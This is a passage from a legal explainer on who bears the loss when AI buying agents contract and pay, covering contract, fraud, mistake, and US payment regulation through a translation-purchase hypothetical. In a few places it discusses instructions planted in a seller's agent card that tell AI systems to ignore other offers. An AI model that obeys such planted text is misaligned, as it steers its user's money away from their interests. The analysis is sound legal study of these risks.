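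The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the dispute over trades between programs, gives some support for treating a machine's terms as an offer. The court drew on two English cases. In one, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and that the customer accepts by paying. In the other, insurers were bound by policies that software had issued under their preset criteria, even though the insurers did not yet know about those policies.

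Larkfield resembles the owner of the ticket machine if its selling agent accepts every lease at a fixed price. But leases vary in length, and a sensible translator would look at the document before quoting. If the agent requests payment after receiving the lease, as in x402's extension to A2A, the request is probably the offer. The card's statements can still become terms of the contract. A payment request may contain little more than an amount and an address, so a court would have to look at the card to find out what the money was for.

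### Terms behind an unopened link

Suppose the page that rules out refunds is linked from Larkfield's card, but neither agent opened it. In *Quoine*, an exchange had posted a "Risk Disclosure Statement" on its website, which said it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". Its user agreement allowed it to change the terms "with or without providing notice". The court still held that the sentence about cancelling trades was not part of the agreement, because users had no reasonable way to know the terms had changed.

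Those users already had a contract with the exchange, so the case is only an analogy for a new customer like Maya. US courts similarly ask whether the business gave reasonable notice of its terms and whether the customer did something that showed agreement.

A link labeled "terms of sale" may be better notice to software than small print is to a person, since the software could have opened it in a second. Maya also relies on the card's refund promise because her agent read the card, so it would be awkward for her to disown a link in the same card. Her better argument is that Larkfield wrote both texts, and that a specific refund promise should prevail over a general page that contradicts it.

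FBT Gibbons thinks a merchant has a stronger case that its terms apply if the buying agent went through the merchant's own checkout. An order sent directly from one program to another, as Maya's was, may leave strong evidence of a purchase but weak evidence that anyone agreed to the terms.

### What Maya would have to prove

The details vary by state, but these are the usual requirements in the United States:

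| Claim | What Maya must show | Is reliance required? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Larkfield broke a term of the contract and caused her loss | No |
| Express warranty | Goods did not match a statement or description that was part of the bargain | Usually no separate proof |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | Larkfield made a false statement of fact, knowingly or recklessly, to induce the purchase, and caused her loss | Yes |
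| Negligent misrepresentation | Larkfield carelessly gave false information in the course of business and caused her loss | Yes, and it must be reasonable |
| Deceptive practice | The statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important | Depends on the state |

Damages for breach of contract are meant to put Maya where she would have been if Larkfield had kept its promise. If a real certified translation costs $290 elsewhere, she can claim her $240 back plus the extra $50. She could also claim a late fee charged by the office, but only if Larkfield had reason to foresee it.

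Express warranty is a particularly useful claim for buyers of goods. Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, a seller's factual statement or promise creates a warranty if it "becomes part of the basis of the bargain" (Hawaii State Legislature, *Express warranties by affirmation, promise, description, sample*).

According to the official comments, reproduced in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, a buyer does not have to show particular reliance on such a statement. Technical specifications can count as a description of the goods, and the labeled fields of a profile would fit that category. A clause disclaiming "all warranties" does not cancel that description.

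In a Hawaii case summarized with the comments, a seller breached a warranty by describing a crane as having 30-inch treads and delivering one with 24-inch treads. But the seller's advertisements created no warranty, because there was no evidence that the buyer had received them during the bargaining or knew about them. Larkfield could likewise argue that its card created no warranty because Maya never saw it. Maya could respond that her agent fetched the card while making the purchase, which is much like receiving a brochure during negotiations. A log of that download would be important evidence.

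Translation is a service, so section 2-313 doesn't directly apply to it. A promise about a service can still be an ordinary contract term, but Maya would have to show that the certification claim was one, without the code's presumption that a seller's statements are part of the bargain. The code's comments also leave courts free to recognize warranties outside sales of goods.

A seller can also be bound by someone else's statement. OregonLaws' *Express warranties by affirmation, promise, description, sample* cites a 1977 case in which a seller who brought a third party's statement into the bargaining could be bound by it. If Larkfield sold printers and copied a reviewer's claim about the printers' speed into its card, it might be bound by that claim.

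Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-313* provides, however, that a seller's mere opinion or praise creates no warranty. Praise swayed the models in Wang's experiments, so an operator may be able to win a sale with words that create no warranty.

### Can anyone lie to a machine?

Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* reports that an English judge decided in *Renault v Fleetpro* (2007) that a person can commit fraud by lying to a computer. Fleetpro ran a scheme that gave airline pilots and their families discounts on new cars. It ordered 217 cars under the scheme's code, but only three were for eligible buyers. An assistant entered the orders into Renault UK's computer system. The judge held that Fleetpro had made a misrepresentation to a machine that would have processed the orders differently if it had received the truth.

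Renault's claim still failed because it could not prove a loss. It had made a profit on every car, and most of the cars would not have been built without the false orders.

The Commercial Court's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025) explains more fully how a system can rely on a statement. Denmark's tax authority wanted to recover about £1.4 billion it had paid on 4,170 invalid refund claims. The clerk who handled most of them processed up to 80 claims a day and did not have to think about what the documents meant.

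The judge gave the example of an online form that the system rejects unless the applicant ticks a particular box. If the designers required the tick because they needed the information it gave, they relied on the applicant's statement in advance. That reliance is completed each time the system accepts a form. The same can be true when a clerk mechanically checks that the box is ticked. The judge called this "systemic reliance".

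But the tax authority could not show that it had designed its process around the statements it complained of, and the judge found that the applicants had never made most of those statements. Its controls were "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent", and the traders had exploited them without deceiving it in the way it alleged. An appeal is due in March 2027, according to Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026).

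Maya's position is better in one respect. She asked for a certified translator before her agent began searching, so her instruction resembles the box that an applicant must tick. But a language model doesn't necessarily reject every profile that fails the requirement. Her agent might have chosen Larkfield for its price or because it came first in the list.

Dechert warns that businesses will struggle to prove reliance if they can't explain how their systems work. Maya knows even less about her agent than a business would, and the provider has the logs. An expert could rerun the search many times, with and without the certification claim, much as Wang tested praise. If the agent rarely chose Larkfield without the claim, that would be good evidence of reliance, though expensive to obtain for a $240 purchase. US courts don't have to follow these English decisions, but they also require reliance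 for fraud and could adopt their reasoning.

Fraud also requires a guilty state of mind on the seller's side. This is easy to find if the operator advertised a certified translator knowing it had none, but harder if the selling agent invented the claim in a conversation and no person knew. Young (2026) argues in *When chatbots mislead* that autonomous systems challenge the law of misrepresentation because that law depends on human intention.

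Negligence fits the invented claim better, and it was the basis of the ruling against Air Canada. In July, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on English law, concluded that a business can't avoid responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports. Such claims will probably depend on whether someone assumed responsibility for the information and whether it was reasonable to rely on it, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*. Many US courts are reluctant to let a buyer turn a broken contract promise into a negligence claim, so Maya may gain little by adding one.

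### What the software could have noticed

Larkfield would have a weak defense to fraud if it replied that Maya's agent could have searched a register of translators in seconds. The Commercial Court's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP Press Summary* (2025) states that a fraudster can't escape liability by arguing that the victim should have spotted the fraud. Similarly, under US law a buyer usually has no duty to investigate, but can't rely on a statement that is obviously false.

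An inadequate automated system can still be deceived, so Dechert goes too far in writing that inadequacy "will be fatal" to a fraud claim. The tax authority lost because it couldn't show that the alleged statements had misled it.

If the agent did read a warning that no certified translator works for Larkfield, agency law might treat Maya as knowing it too. She could answer with *Renault*, where two of the company's own employees had understood the scheme or closed their eyes to it. The judge followed a 1914 ruling that the victim's agent knowing the truth is no defense to deceit. That rule seems sensible for software too, because an operator shouldn't be able to lie in its card and then escape liability by putting the truth where only a program would read it.

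The operator has more arguments available in a negligence case, because Maya's reliance must be reasonable. If most buying agents eventually check professional registers, a court might find it unreasonable to pay without checking. Maya would then lose because her provider chose not to have her agent check.

### Deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive sellers, but consumers can't sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act. They usually sue under state laws against unfair or deceptive practices. Some of these laws also allow extra damages or lawyers' fees.

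The usual test is whether a statement is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. This test helps Maya because the promise of a certified translator would mislead almost anyone who read it. But in some states she must also prove that she relied on the statement or that it caused her loss, which again raises the problem of machine reliance.

The test poorly fits text written to steer software. A person who read an instruction telling all AI systems to ignore other offers would probably be puzzled rather than misled. A court could still ask how such text affects people who shop through the software, or treat the practice as unfair without calling it deceptive.

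### Mistake in *Quoine v B2C2*

The other claims apply when someone misled the buyer. A buyer who simply misunderstood the deal has to rely on the law of mistake, and the judges in *Quoine* disagreed about how to apply that law to programs.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing orders on it, using a program that followed prices elsewhere. In April 2017, it changed some passwords but failed to update the program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders, leaving fewer offers on the exchange. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay the ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

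The best available price was 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed that price as a fallback for times when its software lacked data. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breaking its own rule that a filled order was "irreversible".

Four of the five appeal judges sided with B2C2 on the contract claim. In their view, a mistake must concern a term of the contract. The programs had traded at prices they were designed to accept, and the customers' mistake was assuming that the exchange would work properly.

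The majority added that B2C2 had not known of any mistake. Because the programs were deterministic, the judges considered the state of mind of the programmer, Maxime Boonen, from when he wrote the code until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

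Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The morning after the trades, Boonen had emailed Quoine under the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown". No third party had acquired an interest in the bitcoin, so Mance would have let the trades be undone. The majority thought his approach gave the parties a final chance to reject the trades, which they had chosen to do without.

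Both positions are defensible for trading programs, but the majority's test is difficult to apply to Maya's agent because nobody decided in advance how it would respond to Larkfield's card. The trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that might be said to have "a mind of their own", and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* addresses that problem. Mance's approach doesn't require a court to find a human thought behind each output, but it would make sellers less sure that a completed sale was final.

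The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* sets out the usual US rule, which is more generous than the majority's. It covers a mistake about a basic assumption even if that assumption isn't a term, as long as the mistake has a material effect and the mistaken party does not bear the risk of it. That party must also show either that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

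### A wrong price and a misread profile

Suppose Larkfield means to list certified translation at $240 but misplaces the decimal point and lists it at $2.40, and Maya's agent buys it immediately. Under the majority's approach, a court might ask whether the provider had built the agent to look for pricing errors, or whether Maya had noticed the price before the agent paid. For Mance, the price alone would be enough, since any reasonable buyer would suspect an error. A US court could well agree that Maya had reason to know of the mistake. If Larkfield had typed $200 instead, nobody would have had reason to suspect a mistake, and Larkfield would have to honor the price.

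Maya is in a weaker position if her buying agent misread an honest profile. The Singapore Court of Appeal discussed an 1871 English case in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats, believing they were old. The trainer had to show not only that the farmer knew of this belief, but also that the farmer knew the trainer thought he was being promised old oats. Larkfield knew neither of the equivalent facts about Maya, because its selling agent received a normal order for machine translation.

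US law probably leads to the same result. Larkfield had no reason to know of the error, a $240 loss is hardly unconscionable, and a court might decide that Maya took the risk of her software's mistakes. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. A shop that receives such an order can't tell whether the customer is willing to pay that much or the bot has made a mistake.

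The European Law Institute has proposed a rule that would help Maya more. According to its *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, the model rules on digital assistants limit how far an assistant's actions are attributed to a consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, worried at that event about fairness to traders. Her concern is reasonable because an honest Larkfield would bear the loss from a mistake it could neither see nor prevent. The rules are a model for legislators and do not bind courts.

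### Impostors, steering and directories

Maya can sue an impostor for fraud and breach of contract, but normally not the honest business whose profile the impostor copied.

If the profile contained instructions that steered her agent, Maya's claim is against the operator. Falsely stating that someone has verified the certification fits fraud, but an order to ignore other offers doesn't fit neatly because it isn't a false statement of fact. Maya must also have lost something. If she received a genuine certified translation at a fair price, she has the same problem as Renault. If her agent would otherwise have bought an equally good translation for $200, she could claim the extra $40 she paid.

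A buyer may want to sue the directory that listed the seller, because the directory is easier to find than the seller. But in *Quoine*, the exchange was not a party to its users' trades, even though it matched their orders and charged fees. The judges compared it to a messaging app on which two people make a deal. A directory that only lists agents is even less involved in the sale.

US directories also have a statutory defense under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for information that others provide. It would probably cover a directory that displays Larkfield's card unchanged, but it doesn't protect the directory's own statements. If the directory added a "verified translator" badge without checking, Maya could claim negligent misrepresentation, but she would have to show that her agent relied on the badge.

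A false certification badge would not necessarily undo Maya's purchase. The Singapore Court of Appeal reasoned that a contract stands when a third party's lie leads the buyer to accept an innocent seller's offer. Under that reasoning, if the directory had wrongly labeled an honest machine-translation service as certified, Maya would still owe the service its price.

The European Law Institute's model rules would also require companies that supply digital assistants to warn users about trading partners they know to be problematic. A provider that had received many complaints about Larkfield would have to warn Maya.

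### Getting the $240 back

Maya must first find someone to sue, which is hard if the card names no company. According to a guidance note on Lexis+, EU rules require traders to give consumers a postal address, telephone number and email address. But a dishonest operator can leave these out or invent them.

If Larkfield is a real business in her own state, she could realistically sue in small-claims court. Her best claim there is the refund promise, because she can prove it with a saved card, a payment record and the office's rejection. She should avoid arguing that her buying agent relied on the false terms if she can. The Danish tax authority's trial took 138 days, and hiring one expert to test a buying agent would cost far more than $240.

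If Larkfield is abroad, the buyer may have to deliver the court papers there, win the case, and then ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. That court might also ask for a certified translation. If she paid by card, a complaint to her card issuer would be cheaper.

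## When must a US bank or card issuer refund the payment?

If Maya paid Larkfield by credit card, she has a good claim to a refund from the card issuer, because Larkfield did not deliver the service it promised. If she paid by debit card or bank transfer, she probably has no such claim under federal law. The rules for bank accounts mainly protect customers against payments that somebody else made without permission, and Maya's agent had her permission to buy a certified translation for $240.

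The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover debit cards and most electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z cover credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes both regulations with an official commentary.

Regulation Z gives rights to customers who say they never agreed to a payment and to those who say they agreed but didn't get what they paid for. Regulation E gives customers almost no rights if they agreed to the payment.

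### Unauthorized transfers from a bank account

Under section 1005.2(m) of Regulation E, as reproduced by Lexaris, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. However, the transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave that person the "access device", unless the consumer had already told the bank that the person's transfers were no longer authorized.

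The CFPB defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access that the consumer can use to initiate transfers. A card number or bank login saved in a buying agent probably qualifies.

The exception applies even when someone spends more than the consumer allowed. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives a card to a family member or co-worker is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given. If Maya lends her brother her debit card for $50 of groceries and he buys a $900 television, the bank owes her no refund. She can protect herself against his next purchase by telling the bank he is no longer allowed to use the card, but telling only him is not enough. Likewise, if she no longer wants her agent to make payments, she should tell her bank as well as the provider.

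The exception does not protect a bank when someone obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. Those transfers are unauthorized.

### Is the buying agent a "person" with Maya's card?

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization. Maya gave her card details to a software agent, which is neither, so she did not furnish them to a "person". The exception therefore seems not to apply when the agent pays $340.

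But the word "person" also appears in the main definition, under which a transfer is unauthorized only if a *person* other than the consumer initiated it. If the software isn't a person, Maya probably made the payment herself, using the software as a tool. She would then lose her protection even though the exception doesn't apply.

Maya could argue instead that the provider initiated the payment. The provider is a company, so it counts as a person under the regulation. But she gave the provider her card details when she set up the agent, so the exception applies again. She needs to identify someone who initiated the payment and to whom she did not furnish the access device.

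| Who initiated the payment? | Did Maya furnish that person with the access device? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Maya, using software as her tool | The question doesn't arise | No refund |
| The provider, using card details she entered | Yes | No refund unless she had already notified the bank |
| The provider, using a substitute number from the card network | Arguably not, because the network supplied the number | Probably no refund, since she asked for the arrangement |
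| An attacker who stole the card details from the agent | No | Refund, less any amount she must bear |

Maya has a reasonable policy argument. The commentary's examples are a family member and a co-worker, people whom a customer can judge and perhaps recover the money from. A customer can do neither with a mass-market program. But these are only examples, and the exception doesn't require the customer to know the person well.

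Lawyers and banks disagree about how much the current rules settle. Goodwin considers disputes between users and banks "largely settled" against users who give their credentials to any third party, human or AI. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) leaves open whether a consumer who lets an AI agent into an account has "provided" an access device. That caution is significant because the association represents large retail banks, which would benefit from Goodwin's reading. Goodwin is probably right about an agent that overspends, but its view is less convincing when an attacker has taken control of the agent.

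Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns banks that they may end up bearing the cost of agents' mistakes. Lande gives the example of an AI system that ordered $222 worth of chicken nuggets at McDonald's, and suggests that a customer might claim they were tricked into giving an agent their card by being led to believe it would never do such a thing. This argument could work if a provider advertised a firm spending limit that it knew its software ignored, but not if the cause was an honest programming error, because that isn't fraud.

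Lande also points to the requirement that the consumer receive no benefit. This is a serious obstacle for Maya if the $340 translation was flawless and she used it, because under the definition, it doesn't matter whether the benefit was worth the price.

The bank has the burden of proving that Maya authorized the transfer, as the Consumer Bankers Association notes. This helps customers whose bank has no record of how the payment came about, but it helps Maya less if the bank can show that she connected her card to the agent.

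Maya has a better argument if the bank received a signed mandate with her $300 limit. The exception ends once the consumer has notified the bank that a person's transfers are "no longer authorized". That wording suggests that she must withdraw an earlier permission, but with a mandate the bank has notice in advance that the agent has no authority above $300. She could also call the payment an "incorrect" transfer, a separate kind of error under Regulation E, but both arguments are untested.

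### Liability limits and deadlines for debit cards

When a transfer is unauthorized, the customer may still have to bear part of it. The limits in eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* depend on how quickly the customer reports the problem:

- **Up to $50** if the customer notifies the bank within two business days of learning that someone has stolen the access device or that it is missing.
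- **Up to $500** if the customer takes longer.
- **No limit** on later transfers that the bank could have prevented, if the customer doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* gives an example. A thief steals a card on Monday, and the customer learns of it that day but doesn't report it until Friday. If the thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the customer bears $50 of Tuesday's spending and $450 of Thursday's, for a total of $500. If the amounts are reversed, the customer bears only $150, because most of the loss came before the two-day deadline passed.

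The limits protect customers less when payments are small. In an example from Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a customer promptly reports a stolen card but can still bear an entire $35 charge. If an attacker stole Maya's card details and made a few dozen one-dollar purchases, she might therefore have to pay for all of them.

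Maya would bear none of the loss if the attacker took money without using an access device and she reported it within the 60 days. A customer's carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, doesn't raise any of the limits. So a bank couldn't make Maya bear more of an unauthorized transfer on the grounds that she chose an agent with poor security. An agreement with the bank can't raise her liability for such a transfer either.

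Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, Maya can report an error by phone or in writing within the same 60 days. The bank then has 10 business days to decide, or up to 45 days (90 for debit card purchases from merchants) if it provisionally credits her account within those 10 business days. It may withhold $50 of that credit if it reasonably believes the transfer was unauthorized.

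These procedures don't cover Larkfield's false promise. The regulation's list of errors includes unauthorized and incorrect transfers, bookkeeping mistakes and items missing from a statement, but not a service that differs from the seller's description. Larkfield received the $240 it asked for, so the transfer was not an error under the regulation.

Maya may still get her money back through the debit card's network. The Consumer Bankers Association says the major card networks have voluntarily added protections, including chargeback rights and zero liability for unauthorized payments, so it is worth asking for a chargeback even when Regulation E does not require a refund.

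### Credit cards and apparent authority

Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder is liable for at most $50 of an unauthorized use. In most online cases the cardholder owes nothing, because the issuer can't charge even the $50 when someone ordered with only the card number and other details printed on the card.

The definition of unauthorized use is narrower than Regulation E's, however. The person using the card must have had no actual, implied *or apparent* authority, and the cardholder must have received no benefit. The commentary has much the same rule as Regulation E for a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given. In *What is an unauthorized use of a credit card?*, the CFPB similarly advises consumers that someone who lends out a card may be responsible even if the borrower uses it for a different purpose.

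State law determines whether apparent authority exists, as the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., noted in *DBI Architects v. American Express* (2004). The court drew on an earlier case from New York, *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991). Towers had let the pilot of a leased jet buy fuel with a credit card. The pilot also charged about $89,000 to the card for charter flights that Towers had not approved. Towers had to pay because the fuel sellers had no reason to distinguish those purchases from the approved ones.

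If Larkfield receives a valid card number and doesn't know about Maya's $300 limit, it is in much the same position as the fuel sellers, because a $340 translation would look like any other order.

In *DBI Architects*, an accounting manager used the company's card without permission, and the company kept paying the bills after receiving statements that listed the charges. The court held that these payments created apparent authority for later charges, though not for the earliest ones. By the same reasoning, if Maya's shopping agent exceeds its limits every month and she pays the bill without reading it, she may lose the right to dispute the next excessive purchase as unauthorized.

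These cases concern human users, so they again leave open whether software counts as a "person". Regulation Z also treats a use as unauthorized only if someone other than the cardholder used the card, so a court that treated the software as Maya's tool would not need to decide whether it had apparent authority.

The law treats payments initiated by an attacker differently. In *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB*, the court quoted *Towers* on the statute's purpose, which was largely to protect cardholders from people who get hold of a card that isn't theirs. The commentary treats a transaction as unauthorized if a person obtained the card "or otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud or robbery". This wording is broader than Regulation E's, which covers only a person who obtained the access device that way. The commentary might include someone who hijacks an agent and makes it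 pay without seeing the card number.

The issuer must investigate before it makes a cardholder pay for a disputed use of the card. The commentary suggests comparing the purchase with the cardholder's past spending and checking where the seller delivered the goods. These checks were designed for purchases by people, but an agent may buy from a seller its user has never heard of and receive a file instead of a parcel. Card networks may provide better records. According to Goodwin, Visa requires providers of agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce the limits and keep transaction records.

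### When the service differs from the one agreed

Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, a billing error includes a charge for services that the seller did not deliver "as agreed", so Maya does not have to show that anyone misused her credit card. The commentary's examples include delivery of services different from those agreed upon. An unsigned file from a translation program fits that example well, since Larkfield had promised a translation signed by a certified translator.

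The rule doesn't cover complaints about the quality of a service that the customer has accepted. If a certified translator had signed the document but translated several clauses clumsily, the issuer could reject Maya's claim. It would seem unconvincing for Larkfield to argue that its unsigned translation was merely poor work, because the office needed the certification and Larkfield had advertised it.

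Maya's written notice must reach the issuer within 60 days after the issuer sent the first statement showing the charge. The issuer may accept the notice electronically. After receiving it, the issuer has two complete billing cycles, and no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute. Meanwhile, Maya does not have to pay the disputed amount, and the issuer may not try to collect it or report her as delinquent for withholding it.

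If the issuer fails to follow the dispute procedure, it must generally credit the disputed amount. Once the time for investigating has passed, it also can't use new evidence against the cardholder to take back a credit. The cardholder should send the issuer the same evidence she would use in small-claims court.

Regulation Z also lets her raise her dispute with Larkfield against the card issuer. This right, in section 1026.12(c), covers claims and defenses arising from the purchase, but not tort claims. She should therefore complain that Larkfield broke its contract and avoid presenting the case as a claim for damages for fraud. The two procedures have different conditions:

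| | Billing error | Claims and defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Must Maya contact Larkfield first? | No | Yes, in good faith |
| Deadline | Notice within 60 days after the first statement | No 60-day deadline |
| Minimum purchase | None | More than $50 |
| Distance | No limit | Normally in her state or within 100 miles of her address |
| Can she use it after paying the bill? | Yes | Only for the part still unpaid |
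| Does it cover poor work she accepted? | No | Yes, if she has a valid contract claim or defense |

The distance limit is hard to apply to online purchases. The commentary leaves it to state or other law to determine where an internet transaction takes place. Maya could argue that the purchase happened at her home, but the issuer might place it at the operator's address. She doesn't have to settle the location if she uses the billing error procedure in time.

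She can also dispute only the part of the purchase that is still unpaid. Suppose her statement shows $900, including Larkfield's $240. If she pays $660, under the regulation that money goes toward her other purchases first, so she can still dispute the full $240. If she pays $800, she can dispute only $100. If she pays everything, she loses this right but may still report a billing error.

The right to a refund also depends on the source of the money. Suppose she uses her credit card to put $300 into a wallet on Monday, and her agent spends $240 of it at Larkfield on Friday. The billing error rule for services would not apply to Larkfield's false promise, because the credit funded the wallet and not the purchase. If the wallet can hold dollars, Regulation E may cover it as a prepaid account, but that would protect her only against unauthorized transfers and the other listed errors. A later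 section covers stablecoin wallets, which raise further questions.

### The five purchases compared

The table shows what Maya could probably recover under federal law, not counting chargebacks under network rules. It assumes she reports the problem promptly, pays online with a card number, and uses the translation only in the $340 case. In the planted-instructions case, it assumes she received an uncertified translation for $240.

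| What went wrong | Debit card (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield falsely promised a certified translator | $0 | $240, as a billing error |
| The agent paid $340 despite the $300 limit | $0 | $0 |
| An impostor took $240 and delivered nothing | Probably $0; $190 to $240 if the fraud makes the transfer unauthorized | $240, as a billing error |
| Planted instructions steered the agent | Probably $0; $190 to $240 if the fraud makes the transfer unauthorized | $240, as a billing error |
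| The agent misread an honest offer and paid $240 | $0 | Probably $0 |

The credit card offers much better protection against false terms, but neither card offers much protection against an agent's own mistake. For the $340 payment, Maya gave the agent access to her card and benefited from the translation. Even if she refused to use the translation, she would have to overcome the exception for furnished devices or the rule on apparent authority.

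She might try to reject the $340 translation and report it as a service she did not accept. But Regulation Z also recognizes acceptance by the consumer's "designee", and her agent may have accepted the file within seconds, before she knew the price. State or other law determines whether software can accept a service for its user.

The two regulations differ most clearly in the impostor case. With a credit card, Maya only has to show that the service never arrived. With a debit card, she could argue that the impostor obtained her card number through fraud and then charged it, which would come close to the commentary's description of an unauthorized transfer. The bank could answer that she agreed to this exact charge. Her reasoning would also make every purchase from a dishonest shop unauthorized, including the original purchase from Larkfield.

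The bank seems to have the stronger argument on the agreed $240. If the impostor used the card number again a week later and took $500, Maya would have a good claim to a refund of that second charge. If her agent had sent the $240 by bank transfer instead, her argument for a refund would be even weaker, because the impostor would not have initiated the payment.

Planted instructions raise a similar problem. The text influenced which seller the agent chose, but the agent still made the kind of purchase Maya had asked for. She would have a stronger case that the payment was unauthorized if the text had made the agent send $2,000 to a stranger for nothing. If the seller delivered a genuine certified translation at the advertised price, she would probably get no refund under either regulation.

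In the misreading case, Larkfield delivered the machine translation that the agent ordered. Goodwin expects some customers who regret an agent's choice to claim that the merchant didn't deliver what was agreed. If the issuer believes them, the merchant bears the loss in practice, so an honest Larkfield could lose $240 because of a mistake it didn't make. A merchant with too many chargebacks may also face penalties or lose its card processing.

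Both regulations let a bank correct an account without investigating. The bank may therefore refund $40 to avoid the cost of finding out what Maya typed, even if these rules don't require a refund.

### Bank transfers by businesses

Regulation E protects only consumers. When a business sends a bank transfer, the main law is Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form. Article 4A also covers wire transfers by consumers, according to Goodwin.

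Under Article 4A, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure for checking payment orders, such as a code or a digital signature. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment even if nobody authorized it.

Suppose a small law firm gives its buying agent a signing key and tells it to spend at most $300. The agent signs an order for $340, and the bank checks the signature and pays. The firm probably bears the loss, because the signature check confirms only that the order came from the firm's key, not that the agent followed its instructions.

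The firm could protect itself by giving the bank the limit in writing. Under section 4A-202, a bank that relies on a security procedure must also have followed the customer's written instructions restricting which orders it may accept. The bank need not follow an instruction that conflicts with their agreement, so the firm should agree on the limit with the bank before connecting the agent.

Section 4A-203 also entitles the firm to a refund, but only if the firm proves that the order did not come from someone it had entrusted with payments, or from someone who gained access through a source it controlled. That would be hard to prove if an attacker took over the firm's own agent.

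A business that pays by credit card has somewhat better protection against theft. Regulation Z's $50 cap on liability for unauthorized charges also covers business cards, although a company with 10 or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to different terms. The rules on billing errors and on claims against the issuer apply only to consumer credit, so a firm that bought Larkfield's false certification would have to rely on a chargeback or its contract with Larkfield.

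### No known ruling on AI agents

As of early December 2026, no known court or CFPB ruling had applied these rules to a payment by an AI agent. In January, the Consumer Bankers Association reported that federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on such payments and had not indicated that any was coming soon. Lawyers expect the growing use of agents to lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

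Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky". That fairly describes the rules for overspending and hijacked agents, but it is less accurate for a credit card payment based on a false promise, because Maya can use the billing error procedure without anyone having to decide her agent's legal status.

Without waiting for a ruling, some banks have written terms that make customers bear AI agents' losses, and California is examining whether major banks are doing this unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

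## Can banks and AI companies put the loss on the user by contract?

Banks and AI companies can put only some of the loss on the user by contract. A US bank's contract can make customers bear the losses that federal law already leaves with them, but it can't take away a refund that the law requires. AI companies have more freedom, because no statute sets out who pays when their software buys the wrong thing. Several large banks rewrote their terms in the autumn of 2026, and some of the new clauses seem to go further than the law allows.

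### How the banks changed their terms

In mid-October, large banks began blocking AI agents supplied by other companies. Within one week, they had decided to let these agents see accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Four of the biggest banks rejected agents that used a customer's login.

On October 22, the news site Axios reported that major banks were detecting unauthorized agents in customers' accounts. "Unauthorized" here means not approved by the bank, as customers had often approved the agents themselves. An Axios reporter explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that many customers had given their username and password to an agent the bank had never vetted.

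The new terms followed within weeks. Most of the sequence below comes from Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, and the restriction at PNC comes from The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026).

| Date | Bank | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 27 | JPMorgan Chase | Bars third parties from logging in as the customer; a customer who lets an outside AI in anyway takes on all risks and losses |
| October 27 | Bank of America | Warns customers not to give their login to AI agents |
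| Week of November 16 | Citi | Treats an agent's acts as authorized by the customer |
| Week of November 16 | PNC | Changes its terms and restricts transfers and payments by AI agents it hasn't approved |
| By November 23 | Citizens | Emails customers a similar notice |
| November 24 | Wells Fargo | Treats an agent's requests as the customer's own and asks for proof that the customer has ended its access |

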